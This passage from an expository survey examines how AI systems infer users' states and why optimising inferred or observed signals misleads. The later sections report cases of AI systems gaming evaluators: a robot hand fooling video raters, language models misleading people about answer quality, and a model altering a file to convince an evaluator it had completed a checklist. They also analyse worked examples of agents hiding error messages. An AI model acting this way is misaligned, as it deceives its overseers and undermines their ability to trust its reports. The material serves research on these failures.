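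Following advice isn't good evidence of benefit either. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported acting on its advice about health, careers and relationships. According to the title of the trial's report, the advice did not improve their well-being. The patient could likewise follow all of the assistant's advice and be no better off.

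Few trials compare using AI with not using it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) notes that even Ibrahim and colleagues, who had a group without AI, mainly report comparisons between AIs. Such comparisons can help a developer choose between two designs, but they can't show whether people would be better off using neither.

### Making flourishing the target

Ruan and colleagues want companies and governments to judge AI by its effect on flourishing. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and define a "Return on Flourishing":

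RoF = ΔF / C

Here ΔF is the change in flourishing compared with what would have happened otherwise, and C is the resources spent. F is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, and the weights add up to 1.

Because surveys are slow and expensive, the researchers would combine them with records that organisations already keep, such as sickness absence and use of support services. They acknowledge that these records are ambiguous, since more visits to a counsellor may mean that people are in a worse state or that help has become easier to get. The same problem arose with the anchor model, where a click could mean that a user was interested or was checking what to complain about.

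Adding the dimensions together creates a further problem, because a gain in one can cancel a loss in another. Suppose a companion chatbot raises someone's emotional well-being from 6 to 8 out of 10 while her relationships fall from 7 to 5.5. With equal weights, her flourishing goes up:

(2 − 1.5) / 6 ≈ +0.08

If relationships count twice as much as each of the other dimensions, it goes down:

(2 − 2 × 1.5) / 7 ≈ −0.14

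Both calculations use the same data, so only a judgement about what matters can settle whether the chatbot helped. A geometric mean with equal weights wouldn't show a decline either, because 8 × 5.5 is more than 6 × 7.

Ruan and colleagues recognise this and don't want anyone to approve a system on its total alone. They would require that no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, that no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, and that the result holds up under different weights and measures. The system should also do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning. The company would have to redesign the jobs before extending the system.

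These safeguards make the choices visible, although someone still has to set the thresholds. The proposal is untested. Ruan and colleagues say that the weights have no empirical basis yet and that the formula isn't ready for use as an AI's reward function. That warning matters because they also sketch an objective that adds profit or engagement to flourishing. Gains in either could then offset harm unless the safeguards applied there too.

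Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also want AI systems to actively support flourishing, not only avoid harm. But they object to treating well-being as one quantity to maximise, partly because a system with a hidden idea of the good life could push people towards it in the name of helping them. They want people and communities to choose their systems' aims. For example, a patient might ask the assistant to keep reminding her to exercise, even though she will find the reminders annoying.

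This proposal handles disagreement about well-being better than a fixed formula does, but it depends on how people make the choice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three AIs and pick one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The participants had exchanged only a few messages with each AI, and nobody had asked them what they wanted for their lives.

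## How well do language models infer a user's state from conversation?

In *Know You Before You Speak*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the remark "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks" to show how much a sentence can leave open. A patient who says this to a clinic's assistant may be worried about side effects, pleased with her progress, or thinking of stopping.

A developer can use a language model to estimate a user's state in three main ways. The simplest is to ask the model for a label, such as "anxious". The second is to look for the state in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the user's message. The third is to have the system keep an explicit estimate of the user's state and revise it after each message.

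### Asking for a label

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when it labels the same conversation twice. They divided recordings and transcripts of 15 Polish call-centre calls, 52 minutes in all, into 552 segments. Three models scored every segment four times on 213 measures, from word counts to the customer's mood, frustration and personality.

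The researchers summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares differences between segments with differences between runs. For a single run out of four, it is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + 3W)

where B is the variation between segments (the mean square, in statistical terms) and W is the variation between runs on the same segment. If B is 9 and W is 1, the ICC is 8/12, or 0.67. It is 1 if every run gives a segment the same score, and close to 0 if scores for one segment vary as much as scores for different segments. The study counts 0.90 or more as excellent and less than 0.50 as poor.

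Gemini 2.5 Flash had excellent reliability on 126 measures, GPT-4o audio on 88 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 46. Only 31 measures were excellent in all three models, and 26 were poor in all three. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Risk that the conversation escalates | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.985 |
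| How positive or negative the emotion is | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| The user's frustration | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.658 |
| Extraversion | 0.998 | 0.720 | 0.999 |
| Emotional state, judged from the voice | 0.453 | 0.265 | 0.633 |
| Change in how positive the emotion is | 0.052 | −0.032 | 0.254 |
| Change in how aroused the speaker is | 0.013 | −0.048 | 0.173 |

Many of the measures that did well everywhere are counts, which software could produce without a language model. Among the worst failures were measures of how emotion changes from one turn to the next, which an assistant needs to detect whether its last reply upset the patient.

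This may be partly because changes are harder to measure than levels. If two scores have the same variance and reliability ρ, and correlate at r, their difference has a reliability of (ρ − r) / (1 − r). For example, if each mood score has a reliability of 0.90 and scores from consecutive turns correlate at 0.80, the change between turns has a reliability of only 0.50.

Averaging the four runs greatly increased the number of measures with excellent reliability, to between 98 and 159 depending on the model. But Krzemińska and colleagues recommend averaging mainly for analysing conversations afterwards, because a live system usually has time for only one run.

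A model can also give the same score on every run without matching what the user would report. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored frustration identically every time, but nobody asked the customers whether they were frustrated. The researchers deliberately did not measure accuracy because they don't think people provide a stable reference for such states. That is a good reason not to treat one self-report as the truth, but the customers' answers would still have been useful evidence.

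The models often gave different values even when each was consistent with itself. Of the 31 measures with excellent reliability in all three models, only nine had nearly the same values for every pair of models. If a developer switches models, the same patient could therefore seem more anxious.

Upgrading a model can also make some measures less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more repeatable overall than its predecessor, but among the 12 measures used for personalisation, the number with excellent reliability fell from 11 to 4. All three models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The drop is still a reason to repeat the test after every update.

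Krzemińska and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Cao and Kosinski in which GPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures. Its repeated ratings were consistent (ICCs of 0.95 to 0.98) and correlated with people's ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. This shows that the model can reproduce the public's view of these figures, who might describe themselves quite differently. The agreement was stronger for better-known people, who probably appeared more often in the model's training data.

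### Reading the model's activations

A model may represent something about the user even if nobody asks it for a label. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues looked for such representations in an open chatbot from Meta's Llama 2 family. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations:

P(attribute) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations. Training finds the weights w and constant b that best separate conversations with one kind of user from those with another. The probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

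The researchers showed these estimates on a dashboard beside the chat and let people change them. Changing an estimate altered the model's activations and therefore the chatbot's answers. This is evidence that the model uses the estimates, which finding them with a probe does not establish, because a probe can find information that a model never uses. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing the estimates, which also helped them notice biased answers.

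The 2025 study of relationship-seeking AI described earlier also altered activations, but to control the AI's behavior rather than to infer the user's state.

Unlike age and education, confusion and trust can change within a conversation. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which demographics explained only 1.5% of the variance in how people respond. Knowing the patient's age would therefore do little to help the assistant work out what she meant by "two weeks".

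To train a probe for confusion, a developer would need conversations already labeled by whether the user was confused. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes. If a developer did the same for confusion, the probe would learn how a language model plays a confused person. Developers who look inside the model therefore still need evidence about the user.

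### Keeping a belief from turn to turn

Luo and colleagues built PUMA, a system that keeps an explicit belief about a counselling user's readiness to change. It divides readiness into three stages: precontemplation (the person doesn't accept that there is a problem), contemplation (they accept it but have no plan) and preparation (they have a concrete next step). The method comes from the free energy principle, a theory of how brains handle uncertainty, and works much like the POMDPs described earlier.

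After each message, PUMA is meant to do the following:

1. **Predict the stage.** It starts from its previous belief and works out how its last reply probably changed the user.
2. **Update the belief.** It looks for the belief q that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

   KL(q ‖ prediction) − E_q[log P(message | stage)]

   The first term measures how far q departs from the prediction, and the second rewards q for favouring stages that make the message likely.
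3. **Revise its model of the user.** If the message was surprising, it adjusts its rules about how this user talks at each stage and how they respond to each kind of reply.
4. **Choose an action.** It scores actions such as asking an open question or giving information, and picks the one with the lowest score:

   G(action) = expected remaining uncertainty + expected distance from the preferred outcome

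5. **Write the reply.** It retrieves relevant memories and words the chosen action to suit the user.

If q can be any distribution, the second step gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Suppose the predicted probabilities of the three stages are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the patient says, "Maybe a pill box would help." If people at the three stages say this with probability 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, the updated probabilities are 0.17, 0.55 and 0.28. Contemplation, the second stage, is now the most likely, but the assistant shouldn't assume she has made a plan.

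The fourth step contains a shortcut that could mislead the system. The full theory rewards an action for reducing uncertainty. PUMA's formula counts only the uncertainty left after the action, because Luo and colleagues assume the starting uncertainty is about the same for every action.

Suppose one action would leave uncertainty unchanged at 0.3, and another would reduce it from 1.0 to 0.4. The formula favours the first action on this term, although the system would learn nothing from it. The starting levels could well differ, since PUMA assumes that its actions change the user's state.

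In practice, a language model carries out most of these steps by following prompts. Its belief is a list of short cues, each paired with a stage. To choose an action, the model follows a prompt to consider what the counsellor still needs to learn and what would move the client forward, and then name one action. The prompt includes no instruction to calculate G, so the formulas are a better description of what the system should do than of how it does it.

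### How well did PUMA work?

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA mainly on simulated clients who all began at precontemplation. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, 75.9% of the clients reached preparation, compared with 52% for DIIR, the best of the other automated counsellors. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83% and 59%.

These percentages fit a test with 29 clients, so the first comparison is probably 22 clients against 15. Removing any one of the belief, the world model's input or the action scoring reduced the figure to 62.1%, or 18 clients. A difference of four clients is weak evidence that any one of these parts matters.

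In one example, a parent is worried about giving a child an inhaler. DIIR keeps asking how the parent feels about the decision and makes no progress in 20 turns. PUMA asks what information would help, explains that the inhalers are generally safe, and turns the conversation to second-hand smoke. After eight turns, the parent asks for regular check-ins and help quitting smoking.

The simulator's rules determine what counts as progress, so what looks like good counselling may not be. Each client has a profile with sentences about their beliefs, motivations and acceptable plans. The client moves to contemplation once the counsellor has said something similar enough to 30% of these sentences. After that, each new match raises a readiness score, by 0.5 if it concerns an acceptable plan. The default threshold for preparation is also 0.5, so mentioning a single suitable plan could be enough, whereas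 real people sometimes hear the right suggestion and don't act on it.

A language model rated PUMA's replies an average of 4.37 out of 5 for counselling quality, compared with 3.85 for the human counsellors' replies. The rating model belonged to the same Qwen family as the model that wrote PUMA's replies, and may have scored them higher because of their style. Luo and colleagues say that the simulated results are not direct evidence of clinical effectiveness.

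In a test on 427 annotated turns from existing transcripts, PUMA identified the current stage 68.9% of the time. A plain prompt containing the conversation history did so 66.7% of the time, a difference of about nine turns.

PUMA did better on AnnoMI, a set of 133 counselling transcripts in which experts labelled whether each client remark favoured change, opposed it or was neutral. PUMA was right 63.9% of the time. A plain prompt was right 46.3% of the time with a model of the same size and 60.2% with a model four times larger. This is the most convincing evidence for PUMA because it didn't involve the simulator. But the labels record how experts interpreted the clients' words, and the clients may have interpreted them differently.

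### Training on simulated minds

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated user states to train an assistant instead of giving it an explicit belief about the user. A language model plays a user and keeps a written record of the user's values, mood, current concerns and unresolved goals. At every turn, it updates the record and uses it to write the user's next message. A second assistant, called the Oracle, can read the record and takes it into account when replying.

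The researchers then train a student model on the Oracle's replies without showing it the record. The hope is that the student will learn to respond as if it knew what the user had left unsaid. In the mathematics of the method, the best the student can do is to match the Oracle's average behaviour across all the states that fit the conversation:

q̄(reply | conversation) = E[q(reply | conversation, state)]

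Suppose the "two weeks" remark is equally likely to come from a worried patient or a contented one. The Oracle reassures the first and congratulates the second. A student that learned this perfectly would reassure half of all such patients and congratulate the other half, regardless of how they felt. Asking the patient how she is getting on would be better, but the Oracle already has that information, so it has little reason to demonstrate the question.

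The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23.4% to 56.8% on PrefEval, which tests whether replies follow the user's preferences from earlier in a conversation. The best competing method built on the same model, HumanLM, scored 43.6%, and the commercial model GPT-5-mini scored 90.8%.

Wang and colleagues also used BigToM, a test of reasoning about what characters in stories believe. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly both when the character knows the facts and when they don't. Qwen's score rose from 31% to 44%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 18.5% to 43.3%. The third model, OLMo-3-7B, improved at following preferences but got worse by 8.2 points on beliefs and 7 points on actions, so better personalised replies don't necessarily mean better reasoning about minds.

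Some of the improvement probably came from practice with the test format. The training data included 4,932 question-and-answer examples and 3,312 dialogue examples. Training Llama on the dialogues alone raised its score on PersonaMem-v2, a multiple-choice test about users, only from 23.9% to 24.8%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Training on the questions alone raised it to 38.6%. The dialogues helped much more with writing replies, raising the PrefEval score from 24.5% to 66%.

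The main comparisons don't include a teacher that wrote its replies without seeing the record, so it is hard to tell how much of the student's gain came from the hidden state and how much came from many examples of attentive replies.

### When a simulator writes the answer key

Developers can replay a counselling session with a simulated client to see how the client would answer a different question, which is impossible with a real client. They can also give every counsellor a client in the same condition. And they know the client's state exactly, because they write it down before the client speaks.

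But success therefore shows only that a system can recover an assigned state. Wang and colleagues say that the fields in their record are control variables, not measurements of a real user's mind. People who checked 1,240 of their conversations approved 98% as coherent and consistent with the record. This shows that the simulator followed the record, but real people may not behave as it specifies.

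The simulated patient who admits her confusion, mentioned earlier, shows how large the error can be. Suppose she says "Yes, I understand" only 20% of the time when she doesn't understand. With the other numbers unchanged from the first calculation, a yes would raise the probability that she understands to 0.88, compared with 0.67 for patients who hide their confusion. A system perfectly calibrated on the simulator could therefore be far too confident with real patients who hide theirs.

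### What real conversations show

Behnam and colleagues released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totaling 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days. The messages were rewritten to protect the people's identities. Most earlier tests of conversational memory used invented dialogues, which are usually written so that something said earlier matters later.

In a random sample of 1,169 real messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. When a message did refer back, the median distance to the earlier message was 2,157 messages. A system that looked only at recent messages would find the one it needed 95.9% of the time overall but only 2.2% of the time when it was far back, so a high average can hide almost complete failure in cases that require a long memory.

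The systems were also bad at judging when earlier messages mattered. Detectors built to judge this barely beat chance. When the researchers called the same messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models brought them up 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing from them was needed.

In a further test, three AI agents read each person's full history and described how that person thinks, feels and makes decisions. All three had an F1 score of 0.71, a measure that combines the share of their claims that were right with the share of the right claims they found. They tended to add things the person had never revealed. In one of the paper's examples, a companion with a wrong idea of the user congratulates them on a new job they are unsure about.

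Behnam and colleagues also describe other tests in which models had related problems. On HorizonBench, which uses generated histories, all 25 models tended to choose a user's old preference after it had changed. On OmniBehavior, which uses records of real behaviour, models portrayed people as more average and more agreeable than they were.

Ten people is a very small sample, and two of them account for 73% of the messages. The users' states in the answer key are also inferred. Models derived the descriptions from real conversations and people audited them, so a system earns credit for agreeing with a careful reading of the text. If someone never told the companion that they were drinking heavily, a system that guessed it correctly would lose marks.

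### The dispute over faces

Psychologists have had a similar argument about reading emotion from faces. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common view that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. They found that people express the same emotion in different ways, that the same expression can go with different emotions, and that the patterns vary with culture and situation. The EU's AI Act repeats these objections to explain why it limits emotion recognition.

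Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. Even if the figure were exactly 30%, a scowl could be weak evidence. Suppose that one person in ten is angry and that 10% of the others are scowling too, perhaps because they are concentrating. The probability that a scowling person is angry is then

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09) = 0.25

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others replied that researchers had focused too much on six basic emotions and a few posed expressions. They argued that emotional expression is much richer and that better methods can find more structure in it. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world.

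This is good evidence that faces carry information about situations, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the network learned from human raters' labels and nobody recorded what the people in the videos felt. Both sides can be partly right, since an expression may be informative on average across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to one person at one moment.

Much of the objection applies to text. A frightened patient may write calmly, and "I'm fine" can come from someone who is well, is annoyed or wants to end the conversation. Conventions also differ, so a short message may seem cold to one reader and efficient to another.

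But people can state their feelings directly in text, which they can't do with facial expressions. If a patient writes "I'm scared of the side effects," a system that reports this fear is relying on what she said, and she can correct it if it has misunderstood. The objection is much stronger when a system infers a fear that she never mentioned. Human annotators who check that inference by reading the same message may make the same mistake as the system.

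## Why does optimising an inferred state mislead?

The estimates described so far are all imperfect. They can still be useful to a system that only reads them, but they become less reliable when the system or its developer searches for the options that score highest, because those tend to be options that the estimates overrate.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose the clinic's developers write 1,000 versions of the assistant's explanation and score each one by patients' ratings. The scores correlate at 0.6 with how much the versions really benefit patients. Scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The highest of 1,000 scores is then about 3.2 on average, and the expected benefit of the version that got it is

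0.6 × 3.2 ≈ 1.9

A developer who read the score as the benefit would overestimate the benefit. But a benefit of 1.9 is higher than that of about 97% of the versions, and the chance that the winner is worse than average is about 1%. Testing more versions raises the expected benefit, from 0.9 for the best of 10 to 2.9 for the best of a million. A developer who knows the correlation can predict the benefit by multiplying the top score by 0.6.

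So selection alone does no harm here, but that depends on the distributions being bell curves and on the correlation staying the same among the highest scores.

### How the search can do harm

The errors may instead have a heavy tail, where huge errors are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose a fault in the rating software affects one version in 100, regardless of its quality, and adds a random bonus of up to 100 standard deviations. Among 1,000 versions, about ten get a bonus, and the version with the largest bonus nearly always wins. Its expected benefit is close to zero, about the same as that of a version picked at random. If the developers had tried only ten versions, they would have avoided the fault 90% of the time, and the expected benefit would have been about 0.8.

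In that example, a longer search wastes the effort but still produces an average explanation. A longer search can make the outcome worse than average when raising the score uses up something else that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system whose score includes only some of the attributes people care about. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could take resources from it and raise the score further.

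Suppose the assistant has ten minutes with each patient. It spends d minutes explaining the dose and q minutes answering the patient's questions. The conversation is worth √d + √q to the patient, but the score counts only √d.

| | Minutes on the dose | Minutes on questions | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| After using the spare time | 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
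| At the highest score | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first, the score and the true value rise together. Then the assistant starts taking time from the patient's questions, and she ends up worse off than at the start. A developer who checked only the early results would have concluded that the score was a good guide. Reserving three minutes for questions would have prevented the loss. This fits another of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results, in which the harm depends on how low an omitted attribute can go.

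A system may also raise the score without changing the state at all. In the earlier example, the proxy was the share of patients who say "Yes, I understand", which is 85% with the rates from the first calculation. If the assistant taught every patient perfectly, the share would rise to 95%. If it instead found a wording that got everyone to say yes, the share would rise to 100% without anyone learning anything.

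Comparisons can go wrong in a similar way. If people see two replies and report how much better one is than the other, a system that simply maximises this feedback will learn to offer one excellent reply and one terrible one. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues prove this in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (2024) and propose a method that restricts both replies to ones that might be the best.

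There is also evidence from trained systems, which in three experiments benefited from something the evaluator couldn't see or didn't notice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from a video and sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models could mislead people into overrating their answers and computer programs when those people had too little time or expertise to evaluate them. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model altered a file and convinced a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist. Because that evaluator was simulated, the result is weaker evidence about human evaluators.

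### What happened and what seems to have happened

Lang and colleagues, whose theory of RLHF drops the assumption that evaluators see everything, work out when this should happen. Their model distinguishes the value of what happened from the value of what seems to have happened:

- **The true return, G(s),** is the total value of a course of events s, by the evaluator's own standards.
- **The evaluator's belief, B(s | o),** is the probability she gives to each course of events after seeing the observation o.
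- **The return as it looks to her, G_obs(s),** is the average of G over everything she thinks may have happened, weighted by her belief.

If things look better than they are, the difference is the overestimation error. If they look worse than they are, it is the underestimation error:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

The evaluator prefers the better-looking of two observations more consistently when the difference in how they look to her is bigger. Given enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF therefore learns G_obs, which measures how good things look to her, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect what the system should do. It then trains the system to maximise how good things look. This happens only because the evaluator can't see everything, since she is honest and knows what she wants.

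Lang and colleagues define two ways a trained system can go wrong, both measured against the best possible behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the system's behaviour looks better than the best possible behaviour would, and the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the system gives up something of value to make a good impression, so its behaviour is worse but the evaluator underestimates it less. "Deceptive" here means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require any intent to deceive.

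The paper's main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always look the same. Under this assumption, if a policy (a rule for choosing actions) looks the best but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that does not look the best.

The reason is short. Write J for a policy's average true return, J_obs for its average return as it looks, and Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for its average errors. For every policy,

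J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

The second policy looks better than the first but is worse, so the left side is larger for the second policy. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, because her judgements would then be right on average even if she saw nothing. An evaluator who knew that much would have little need to compare transcripts.

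### The hidden error and the verbose log

In the earlier software example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. If the installation fails, hiding the error message subtracts 1 more, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

The following table uses two of Lang and colleagues' settings. In the first, CUDA installs half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log that mentions only the driver thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failed CUDA installation instead of stopping after the driver. In the second, CUDA installs 10% of the time, and she thinks that chance is 90%.

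| | First setting: true value | How it looks | Second setting: true value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the agent should try CUDA and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. This is deceptive inflation, because a hidden failure is worth −5 in total but looks worth −2. A little more suspicion wouldn't prevent it, since hiding errors looks best unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

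In the second setting, the agent should stop after the driver. But the evaluator is now so suspicious of short logs that the agent does better through overjustification, attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

No level of suspicion would solve the problem in the second setting. Trying CUDA with errors hidden produces the same log as stopping if it fails, and a better log if it succeeds. It therefore always looks better than stopping, so a model trained with ordinary RLHF never learns to stop.

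In the other example, the agent has installed Python, worth 1 point, and can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and the two are equally likely. By default, the log records only errors, so a success leaves no message. The agent can turn on verbose logging to prove that it succeeded, but this fills the log with details the evaluator doesn't want, which subtracts 1 point.

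| | True value | To an evaluator who thinks silence means success 10% of the time | To one who thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Install NumPy, default log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The sceptical evaluator teaches the agent to produce the needless log. The trusting one teaches it to stop after installing Python and get credit for a NumPy installation it never attempted. Trying NumPy with the default log is the best choice, but it never looks best to either evaluator. Evaluators may take a log that is silent about NumPy as a sign of success, and the log is always silent if the agent stops after Python, but only half the time if it tries NumPy.

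These examples are deliberately simple, and a real evaluator could just check whether NumPy was installed. That would be harder with thousands of lines of logs, the situation Lang and colleagues have in mind.

### Would it help to know what the evaluator believes?

Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's judgement of what she saw as a judgement of what happened. A developer who knew her beliefs could correct for this. In the NumPy example, a silent log looks worth 1.5 points to the sceptical evaluator, who gives success a 10% chance. Suppose her judgements of other logs show that stopping after Python is worth 1. The value x of a silent success then follows:

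0.1x + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so x = 6

The system can now work out that installing NumPy with the default log is best, even though the evaluator never judged it that way.

The correction may fail in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether the agent hid errors or left them visible. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. The system can then learn from her feedback only that they are worth 11 points on average. Both are truly worth 11, but her feedback would fit equally well if a success were worth 0 with errors visible and 22 with errors hidden. A system that settled on the second pair of values would hide errors even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

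Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is every change to the values that averages to zero over the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she observes. More comparisons can't remove it, for the same reason that more patients couldn't separate the loadings of two tests. In one of their examples, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to even worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

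Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four settings: the two CUDA settings above, and NumPy with the sceptical and the trusting evaluator. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four, while RLHF with a model of the evaluator's belief learned the best behaviour in three. In the first CUDA setting, it still hid errors. In the second, it found the best behaviour even though the ambiguity remained, which they attribute to luck. The correction therefore really succeeded only in the two NumPy settings, where the mathematics had already shown that the correct values could be recovered.

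The simulation also gave the system the evaluator's exact beliefs and the exact probability of each of her choices, which nobody has for a real person. Another theorem from the same work is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré's follow-up assumes that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw, because real people don't keep a probability for every possible sequence of events. The true value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about it. Her rating is the same sum, but over the features she believes are there.

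In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews code and misses a security flaw. Suppose she values validity at 3 and a flaw at −5 (the numbers are invented here), and gives the flawed code a 3. A system that accounted for the flaw but not for her missing it would infer that flaws don't matter to her. If it also modelled her belief that the code had no flaw, it would attribute the 3 to validity alone.

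The value of a flaw is still unknown. If the evaluator never notices one, any value fits her ratings, even a positive one, and the system could learn to write vulnerable code. But if she spots a flaw in another valid program and rates it −2, the system can infer that a flaw is worth −2 − 3 = −5 and apply that value to the program she misjudged. The system can therefore learn the correct values from evaluators who make mistakes, as long as it knows what they believed and their beliefs cover enough combinations of features.

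A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. A model with more features is more likely to include the right ones, but it has at least as much ambiguity as the true model and may need more ratings to resolve it. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, which researchers can partly translate into concepts that people recognise. The proposal is preliminary, and the work is theoretical.

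### Asking the AI what it knows

Another approach is to get the missing information from the AI. An agent that hid an error message may well have information about the error that the evaluator lacks. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting this information out "eliciting latent knowledge". Training an AI on questions that people can check doesn't solve it, because an AI that reports what it knows can give the same answers to those questions as one that reports what a person would conclude, and the two can then differ when nobody can check. The AI may also represent the situation in terms that don't match human concepts. Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved in 2024. They also mention a more ordinary remedy, combining many judgements based on partial observations with a few based on the full record, which take more effort.

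### When the hidden event is in someone's mind

Much of this theory also applies to the patient who says "Yes, I understand". The course of events includes both what she said and what she understood, but a person who evaluates the transcript sees only what she said. Observations defined this way are deterministic, because the same events always produce the same transcript. The theorem therefore applies even though patients who don't understand sometimes say yes and sometimes say no.

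In the first calculation about the patient, 67% of those who said yes understood. Suppose the evaluator thinks the figure is 90%. A conversation is worth 10 points if the patient understands at the end and −10 if she doesn't. The assistant can end the conversation after she says yes, or explain again, which subtracts 2 points for the patient's time and helps half of those who hadn't understood to understand.

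| | Who understands, in fact | True value | Who understands, according to the evaluator | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End after the yes | 67% | 3.4 | 90% | 8 |
| Explain again | 83.5% | 4.7 | 95% | 7 |

The assistant should explain again, but RLHF would train it to stop, because a second explanation seems like a waste of time to someone who thinks nearly everyone understood the first. Stopping meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since it looks better and has a higher average overestimation error (5.9 compared with 3.1), even though the assistant has hidden nothing and told no lies.

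An evaluator who distrusted every patient's "yes, I understand" could lead the assistant to check too much. It might make every patient repeat the dose three times, even a retired pharmacist, so that the transcript left no doubt that they understood.

But the theory needs several additions to fit this case. Lang and colleagues assume that the AI sees everything that happens and the evaluator sees only part of it. Here, neither the evaluator nor the assistant can see whether the patient understood. Even if the assistant had learned exactly how much people value understanding, it would still need its own belief about whether this patient understood, as in a POMDP. For the same reason, eliciting its latent knowledge would help only as far as the conversation contained evidence that the evaluator had missed.

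Evaluators' errors about what a patient understood are also harder to measure than their errors about an installation, because only the installation has a full log that a researcher can compare with the evaluators' beliefs.

Lang and Forré's method has a similar gap. If evaluators read some transcripts along with the patients' pill counts, they would notice misunderstandings they would otherwise miss, and their ratings would show how bad they think a misunderstanding is. But the method also assumes that the system knows which features are truly present in each conversation, and nobody knows whether a patient understood.

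Lang and colleagues leave out systems that report on their own results. An assistant that wrote "patient understood" in the medical record would supply part of the evidence people use to judge it.

### When the evaluator's own state changes

All these examples assume that the evaluator's standards and mood stay the same. Kausik and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a person reading a language model's output may become amused, frustrated or more confident that the text is making progress. This internal state depends on everything that has happened so far, and it affects how satisfied the person is at each point. The system observes the ratings but not the state. The model fits the patient well if she rates the assistant herself, because a clumsy remark about side effects may lower her opinion of everything that follows.

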